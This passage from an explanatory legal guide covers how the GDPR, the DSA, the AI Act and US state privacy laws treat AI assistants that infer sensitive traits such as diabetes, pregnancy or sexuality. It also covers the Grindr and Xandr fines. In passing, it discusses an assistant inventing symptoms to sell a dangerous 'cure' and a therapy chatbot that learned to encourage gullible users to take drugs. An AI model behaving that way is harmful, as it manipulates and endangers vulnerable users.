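Short retention also limits what anyone can infer. In the earlier illustration, 8% of users had diabetes, and they asked for low-sugar dinners three times as often as everyone else. If the woman asks once a fortnight and the company deletes requests after four weeks, it holds two at a time. Treating those two requests as independent evidence gives a 44% probability that she has diabetes. A year's log would hold 26 requests, and the same calculation would make diabetes look almost certain, though it would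 be badly overconfident because one person's requests aren't independent. Notes based on the requests must expire too, or they will remain after the requests are deleted.

Article 25 requires the company to build data protection into the system's design and to process by default only the personal data necessary for each purpose. Health inference should therefore be off until a user turns it on, rather than on until the user finds an off switch deep in the settings. The company should keep its design decisions and test results as evidence.

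Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk. Large-scale processing of special category data always needs one, so the company should start with this assessment. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to users, and set out measures to address them. The tests in earlier sections can supply much of the evidence, such as what the assistant saves and what its messages reveal. If the company considers only hackers, it will miss harm from a system that works as intended, such as when an advert for glucose monitors appears on a shared screen.

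If the assessment shows that the company's measures can't bring down a high risk, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to give advice and can take six more. The company must also review the assessment when the risk changes. Switching to a stronger language model changes the risk, even if the company's own code stays the same, because the new model may infer traits the old one missed.

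### What Article 22 prohibits

Many people believe that Article 22 bans profiling. It doesn't. The company can profile its users as long as it meets the duties above. Article 22 restricts certain decisions, and it applies only if three conditions hold, which the Court of Justice set out in the SCHUFA case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023):

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which can include profiling.
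3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly.

The Court held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions whether or not the person objects. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the decision. If the decision uses special category data, a contract isn't enough, and the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. (The Digital Omnibus could still change the contract exception.)

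The Court first interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

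The Court disagreed with SCHUFA. Banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so producing the score was itself a decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score because it hadn't made the loan decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling matters for the meal planner if the planner sells its guesses. If it sold a life insurer a diabetes score for each applicant, and the insurer almost always refused people with high scores, the planner would be making decisions under Article 22. It couldn't defend itself by saying that the insurer turned the applicant down.

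### When a recommendation or advert crosses the line

The GDPR doesn't define "similarly significantly". The main official guidance is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board. Its criteria are whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes or discriminates against them. Under the guidelines, targeted adverts usually don't meet this standard, but could if the profiling is intrusive or the advertiser exploits a known weakness. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans.

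The table applies these tests to the planner. Only the automatic refusal of insurance closely resembles a case the Court has decided.

| What happens | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The planner leaves desserts out of her meal plan | No, since she can easily ask for one |
| It shows her an advert for a glucose monitor | Normally not |
| It keeps advertising an expensive "cure" to users it rates as frightened about their health | Possibly |
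| It closes her account because it considers her too ill for its advice | Depends on how much she relies on it and what else she could use |
| An insurer's software refuses her cover because of the planner's score | Yes, and producing the score is itself a decision |
| An insurer's employee reads her file and can overrule the score | Not if the review is genuine, but the score may still count if the employee nearly always follows it |

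Even where a row doesn't list Article 22, other GDPR duties can apply. For example, the company still needs explicit consent for the glucose monitor advert if it chose the advert by guessing that the user has diabetes.

### What explanation the company owes

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice had to rule on how much the agency must explain, not on whether such a small contract is significant enough for Article 22.

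According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the controller thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she can see.

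To explain the insurance score, the planner could write: "We used your 14 recipe requests from March to May. Nine were for low-sugar meals. With five or fewer low-sugar requests, your score would have been below the insurer's limit." She could then reply that the nine requests were for her father.

Language models make this duty harder to meet. The company could prompt the model to explain her high score, but the explanation may not match the real cause, and the Court requires an explanation of the procedure the controller actually applied. A more reliable method is to rerun the scoring several times with some requests removed and report which removals changed the result.

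The right to an explanation of the model's logic is clearest for decisions under Article 22. If the planner only leaves out desserts, the user can still get the note and the purpose behind it, but she may have no right to that explanation.

### Can a user contest the inference itself?

If a system records that a user "has diabetes" and she doesn't, she can have the record corrected. A record that she is "70% likely to have diabetes" is harder to challenge, because it may be correct about people who make similar requests even if she doesn't have it. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a surgery whose software puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never develops it, though he can add his own statement to it. A company could therefore make its guesses much harder to correct by storing them as probabilities.

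The *Nowak* case, about comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper, has a similar limit. The Court said the comments could be inaccurate if, for instance, someone had mixed up the scripts, but it did not let candidates use the right to correction to get a better mark.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law protects people poorly against what companies infer about them. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose, and that the data and methods are reliable. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

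Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued instead, in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (in Our Opinion)!* (2020), that the GDPR's duty of accuracy already applies to opinions about people. If they are right, the woman could challenge a poorly supported guess without any new right. The company would then have to show that the guess met the accuracy standard, because Article 5 makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance.

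That would deal only with inaccurate inferences. A planner that detects diabetes very reliably would pass any accuracy test, but some users would still object to being screened for it. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two conditions could stop such a planner. However, "acceptable" is vague, and the company would be the first to judge its own inferences.

The Court has since moved partway towards their proposal. In SCHUFA, it said that national laws allowing automated decisions must make companies use appropriate statistical methods and keep the risk of errors low. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles people to an explanation they can use to challenge a decision. Both rulings concern Article 22, so they do little for someone who objects only to a note in memory. Her best option is usually to withdraw consent and ask for erasure, because she then doesn't have to prove that the guess is wrong.

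### Testing for a trait without a register of who has it

To measure how often the planner infers diabetes correctly, an auditor has to know which users have diabetes. Collecting that information is itself processing of special category data, even when it shows that someone doesn't have the condition. An auditor can postpone collecting it by testing first with invented accounts. These tests can show whether the planner saves or uses an inference, but not how often the inference is right about real users.

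For that, the auditor needs volunteers who give explicit consent to the test as a separate purpose. If 8% of users have diabetes, a random sample would need about 1,250 people to include 100 who have it. Recruiting 100 people with diabetes and 100 without would require far fewer health records, but the auditor then has to correct for the artificial balance. Suppose the planner flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. In this sample, 89% of the flagged people have diabetes. Among real users, the share would be

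$$\frac{0.08\times0.80}{0.08\times0.80+0.92\times0.10}\approx0.41$$

The result depends heavily on only 10 false alarms. With 100 people, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be about 4% to 16%, which would put the share anywhere from 63% down to 30%. Recruiting more people without diabetes is therefore worthwhile, and they are easier to find. Volunteers may also differ from other users, particularly those who hide their illness, and this kind of correction can't fix that.

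### Norway's fines over Grindr data

The most relevant penalties come from Norway, which isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR, and concern the dating app Grindr. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that Grindr was sharing its users' data with advertising companies. The data included advertising IDs, IP addresses and GPS locations, according to *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021), the decision by Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The council named five companies in its complaint, including Xandr, which Microsoft later bought.

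Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, fined Grindr NOK 65 million (about €6.5 million). It found that Grindr lacked the valid consent it needed to share that someone was a user, since this strongly indicates that the person belongs to a sexual minority, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC*. The Norwegian Consumer Council had also asked the authority to make Grindr delete the illegally collected data and ensure that the recipients did the same, but the decision didn't address this request, according to the council's *Grindr hit with € 6.2 million fine*.

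The Oslo District Court upheld the fine against Grindr in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Datatilsynet investigation into Grindr for disclosure of user information to third parties*, and the Borgarting Court of Appeal did the same in October 2025. The appeal court found that Grindr had tied consent to using the app, so users had no real choice, and that its seven-and-a-half-page privacy policy did not make clear who received the data. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* reports that the court also found the breach intentional.

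On 2 October 2026 Datatilsynet fined Xandr NOK 92 million (about €8.5 million). Anadolu Ajansı's *Norveç, kişisel verileri izinsiz paylaşan Microsoft'un reklam platformu Xandr'e para cezası verdi* (2026) quotes Datatilsynet's director as saying that this is the highest fine it has ever imposed. Xandr ran *real-time bidding*, in which advertisers receive details about an app's user and bid within a fraction of a second to show that person an advert. It had processed at least the fact that people were using Grindr, their advertising IDs and their IP addresses.

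Xandr argued that it was only following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for getting consent. Datatilsynet found that Xandr was a joint controller and had relied on invalid consent. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000* (2026) states that "accountability cannot be outsourced", so each joint controller has to check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing. An advertising firm that buys the meal planner's diabetes label would have to make the same checks.

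In both cases, the trait was nearly explicit in the data. Most people use Grindr because of their sexual orientation, but most people who want a low-sugar dinner don't have diabetes. The fines therefore don't show how an authority would treat an advertising firm that received only a log of recipes.

Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that Xandr knew about the investigation when it deleted records of how it had handled the data from Grindr. He also reports that Datatilsynet based the maximum fine on Xandr's own turnover, which capped it at €20 million. Using Microsoft's would have allowed a fine of billions.

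A lawyer at noyb, the campaign group that helped to bring the complaint, calls the decision "a valuable precedent" in noyb's *Privacy win* (2026). The decision came nearly seven years after the complaint and penalised processing that took place between July 2018 and April 2020. Microsoft has said that the breaches may predate its purchase of Xandr, and the dates support this, since it bought the company in June 2022. Xandr had three weeks to appeal, according to Chen's *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (2026).

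## Applying other European and American rules

A company that complies with the GDPR must also follow other laws that regulate particular uses of an inference, such as showing an advert or ranking a feed. Some of these laws forbid a use even if the user has agreed to it. In the EU, the main ones are the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2024 regulation on political advertising, and the AI Act. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so what a company may do there depends on the state and on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency.

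| What the company does in the EU | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an advert on a platform by inferred health, religion, politics or sexuality | DSA, Article 26(3) | Banned, even with consent |
| Shows a child on a platform an advert based on any profile | DSA, Article 28(2) | Banned if the platform is reasonably certain of the user's age |
| Ranks a very large platform's feed by profile | DSA, Article 38 | Allowed, but users must have an option without profiling |
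| Uses personal data to target a political advert online | Political advertising regulation, Article 18 | Needs separate explicit consent, and can't use sensitive profiling |
| Manipulates people or exploits certain vulnerabilities | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Banned if significant harm is likely |
| Infers religion or sexuality from a face or voice | AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
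| Infers religion or sexuality from likes or chats | None of these | The GDPR applies |

### Adverts and feeds on online platforms

Article 26(3) of the DSA, as adopted by the Council of the European Union, bars online platforms from presenting adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. The article takes both terms from the GDPR, so the Court of Justice's broad reading of sensitive data matters here too. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) give the example of a company that infers religion from visits to places of worship or purchases of particular foods, then uses it to choose adverts. The ban applies even if the user has given explicit consent or another company did the profiling. These guidelines are the consultation draft. The board adopted the final version on 17 September 2026, according to Digital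 Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025*, so a company should check the final wording.

The ban in Article 26(3) may not cover an assistant. Article 3 defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. A standalone assistant probably isn't a platform, because its chats are private, so the ban wouldn't apply to an advert beneath its answers. A social network is a platform, so the ban applies if it uses chats with its own chatbot to choose adverts for its feed. It also applies if a standalone assistant passes the label "probably pregnant" to the network, because the ban depends on where the advert appears, not where the inference was made.

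Small companies are exempt from this part of the DSA unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. The small company with the meal planner would therefore not have to follow Article 26(3) even if it added a public recipe forum, but it would still need explicit consent under the GDPR.

Article 28(2) is stricter for children. A platform can't show them adverts based on any profiling, even of their taste in shoes, if it is reasonably certain that they are minors. It doesn't have to collect more data to find out whether they are, but a platform that has already predicted with high confidence that a user is 15 would struggle to argue that it didn't know. The DSA counts something as an advert only if someone pays the platform to promote it. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, an audit of TikTok, points out that the ban therefore doesn't cover influencers' paid promotions.

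Neither ban covers unpaid recommendations, so a video platform can still fill a woman's feed with fertility diaries. Article 27 requires the platform to explain in its terms and conditions the main criteria behind its recommendations. Under Article 38, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. According to the European Parliament's summary, this rule also applies to very large search engines. The EDPB says platforms should present the options equally and stop collecting data to profile the user while the version without profiling is on. A paired test can check part of this. With profiling off, two accounts with different viewing histories should get the same recommendations apart from random variation.

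Auditors can also use the public advert repositories that Article 39 requires of very large platforms, which must list the main criteria used to include or exclude groups of people. CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) reports that major brands and public and financial institutions appeared to have targeted adverts on X by politics, sexual orientation, religion and health. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* says the fine was for breaching transparency duties, including faults in the repository, not for the targeting. Repositories also show what advertisers asked for more clearly than they show which traits the platform's software inferred when selecting who would see an advert.

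### Political adverts

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers online political adverts wherever they appear, so a standalone assistant can't avoid it by not being a platform. Article 18 allows a company to use personal data to target or deliver such an advert only if it meets three conditions:

- It collected the data from the person.
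- The person gave explicit consent to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting doesn't involve profiling with special category data.

A guess that someone votes Green fails the last condition, even if the person has consented. A guess that someone worries about rent is harder to classify. It isn't special category data, but the person never supplied it, so the company may not have "collected" it from them. The EDPB (2026) was still consulting on guidelines for this regulation in March.

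Users who refuse consent must get an equivalent service without political adverts. Those who agree must be able to learn why they saw an advert and whether AI helped to target it. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR. Parties can still write to their own members using subscription data, as long as they don't use it to decide who gets which message.

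### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* dates the first eight bans to 2 February 2025. An amending regulation added two more that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these two concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect the inference of traits.

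The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary personalised adverts fall well short of these conditions, but an assistant that invents symptoms to sell a frightened user a dangerous "cure" could meet them.

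The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't require deception, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Targeting people in deep debt with ruinous loans could violate it. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage gullible users to take drugs is a harder case. The ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so the developer couldn't defend itself by saying it never intended the harm. But gullibility isn't on the list, so an authority would have to connect it to a listed vulnerability, such as one due to a user's age.

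The ban on biometric categorisation covers only systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. "Behavioural" here means how a body moves or acts, not what a person chooses to watch or write. The ban applies if a voice assistant infers that a man is gay from the sound of his voice, but not if it infers this from a transcript of his words, even though the harm to him may be identical. Inferring an illness from a face also falls outside this ban, because health isn't on the list.

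### California's right to see an inference

Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, concluded that the California Consumer Privacy Act entitles people to see what a business has inferred about them. Rob Bonta is California's Attorney General, and a member of the state's legislature had asked his office the question. Courts usually give the Attorney General's opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

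Under the opinion, an inference is personal information if the business drew it from a kind of information listed in the Act, such as purchases, online activity or location, and uses it to profile the person by predicting something about them. A business must therefore disclose that it has recorded a customer as "probably pregnant", even if it drew the inference entirely from public records, but it doesn't have to disclose a full postcode that it worked out for one delivery and then deleted.

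The legislator suggested in the letter that a business hasn't "collected" an inference it generated itself. Bonta and Lee replied that the Act covers information collected *about* a person, not only *from* them. The legislator also raised the concern that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. Bonta and Lee accepted that an algorithm can be a trade secret, but said the Act requires a business to disclose only the inferences the algorithm produced about the individual. A business that claims an inference is itself a trade secret has to prove it.

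The right to delete is narrower, because it covers only information the business collected from the person. A Californian may therefore be able to see a business's guess about whether she is pregnant without a clear right to have it deleted. The Act also excludes many small businesses and lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

### Consent in four states

Later amendments to the California Act, in force since 2023, added a right to correct inaccurate information and a category of sensitive information that includes health, religion and sexual orientation. Businesses can use this sensitive information without an adult's consent, but people can tell a business to limit that use to purposes such as providing the service they asked for. The right to limit use applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about them.

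Three other states go further:

- **Colorado.** The rules under the Colorado Privacy Act define "sensitive data inferences", which include guesses about health, religion and sexual orientation, and normally require consent for them. There is an exception for a guess with an obvious purpose that the company uses for nothing else, doesn't share and deletes within 24 hours. Leaving desserts out of tonight's menu might qualify, but a stored advertising label wouldn't.
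- **Washington.** The My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The state's Attorney General gives the example of a retailer's pregnancy score based on shopping, which is what Target was reported to have built. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs them to provide what the person asked for, and selling them requires a signed authorisation.
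- **Maryland.** The Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and applies to processing from April 2026. A company can collect or use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, and can't sell them at all. Consent doesn't remove either limit.

None of the four state laws lists political opinion as sensitive in its own right, so Europeans have much stronger protection against political inferences. States amend these laws often, so a company should check the current code before relying on one.

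The four laws also give more weight to a company's purpose than EU law does. Colorado's rules cover inferences a company *uses* to indicate a trait, and Maryland's definition of health data covers data a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. The Court of Justice treats data as sensitive if they can reveal a trait, whatever the company's purpose.

### What the FTC has done

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. In its 2024 case against Avast, a maker of antivirus software, it alleged that the company had sold detailed browsing records while promising to protect users from tracking. These records could reveal religious beliefs, health concerns and political leanings. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million, stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising, and delete the data it had passed to its subsidiary and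 any algorithms derived from that data.

Two cases from December 2024 dealt with inferences more directly. The FTC alleged that the data broker Gravy Analytics had sold sensitive characteristics derived from people's locations, including medical decisions, political activities and religious views. It alleged that another broker, Mobilewalla, had built advertising audiences that included pregnant women, partly from data gathered in real-time advert auctions. Both orders restrict the use of sensitive location data. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the inferences were unlawful, and the orders bind only the companies that signed them.

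In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they assess risks to children and teenagers and how they use or share personal information from users' conversations. The FTC issued the orders for a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. The question about personal information could cover inferred traits, but the FTC's announcement didn't mention them.

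### One fertility advert, two legal systems

Suppose a woman who has never mentioned wanting a child asks an assistant how to sleep better and what to eat, and then sees an advert for a fertility clinic. How the law applies depends on why the advert appeared. The clinic may have paid to reach all women aged 25 to 40, the software may have matched the advert to the word "diet", or the assistant may have labelled her "probably trying to conceive". An access request might reveal the label, and a test with pairs of new accounts could show whether the questions trigger the advert.

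If there was a label, and the company is large enough for each law to apply, the rules compare like this:

| Where | Consent | Notice | What she can get | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, standalone assistant | Explicit, before the inference | When the company collects her data | A copy, erasure, compensation for proven damage | She can, as can data protection authorities |
| EU, on a social network | None is enough | As above, plus an explanation reachable from the advert | As above, plus compensation for loss from a DSA breach | As above, plus DSA regulators |
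| California | Not needed, but she can limit the use | When the company collects her data | A copy and correction | The state only |
| Colorado | Needed | Privacy notice | A copy, correction, deletion | The state only |
| Washington | Needed, since the advert isn't part of the service | Separate health data policy | A copy, deletion, damages | She can, as can the state |
| Maryland | None is enough | Privacy notice | A copy, correction, deletion | Mainly the state |

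The DSA gives users a right to compensation (Oireachtas, 2023) and lets them ask an organisation to exercise their rights for them. Of the four states, only Washington's law clearly lets a user sue over the inference itself, but she would have to show an injury to her business or property, which a single unwelcome advert rarely causes. The GDPR also allows compensation for distress, if she can prove it. In California, she might have a claim under another law, for instance if an outside company had secretly recorded her chat.

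The AI Act would probably not help her, since an ordinary advert for a clinic neither manipulates her nor exploits one of the vulnerabilities the Act lists. The FTC could act if the company had promised not to use health information for adverts, but she couldn't bring that case herself.

The rules are hardest to apply when the system stores no label for the sensitive attribute. For example, a company might train a model to predict who will click on each advert, and the model might learn that women who ask about sleep and diet often click on adverts for fertility clinics. Nobody at the company has decided that a particular woman wants a child, and the company has stored no note that she does. In the EU, she could still argue that the data are sensitive, because the company's purpose doesn't matter. Her case would be harder under the American definitions, because the company could say it was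 predicting clicks rather than identifying anyone's health status.
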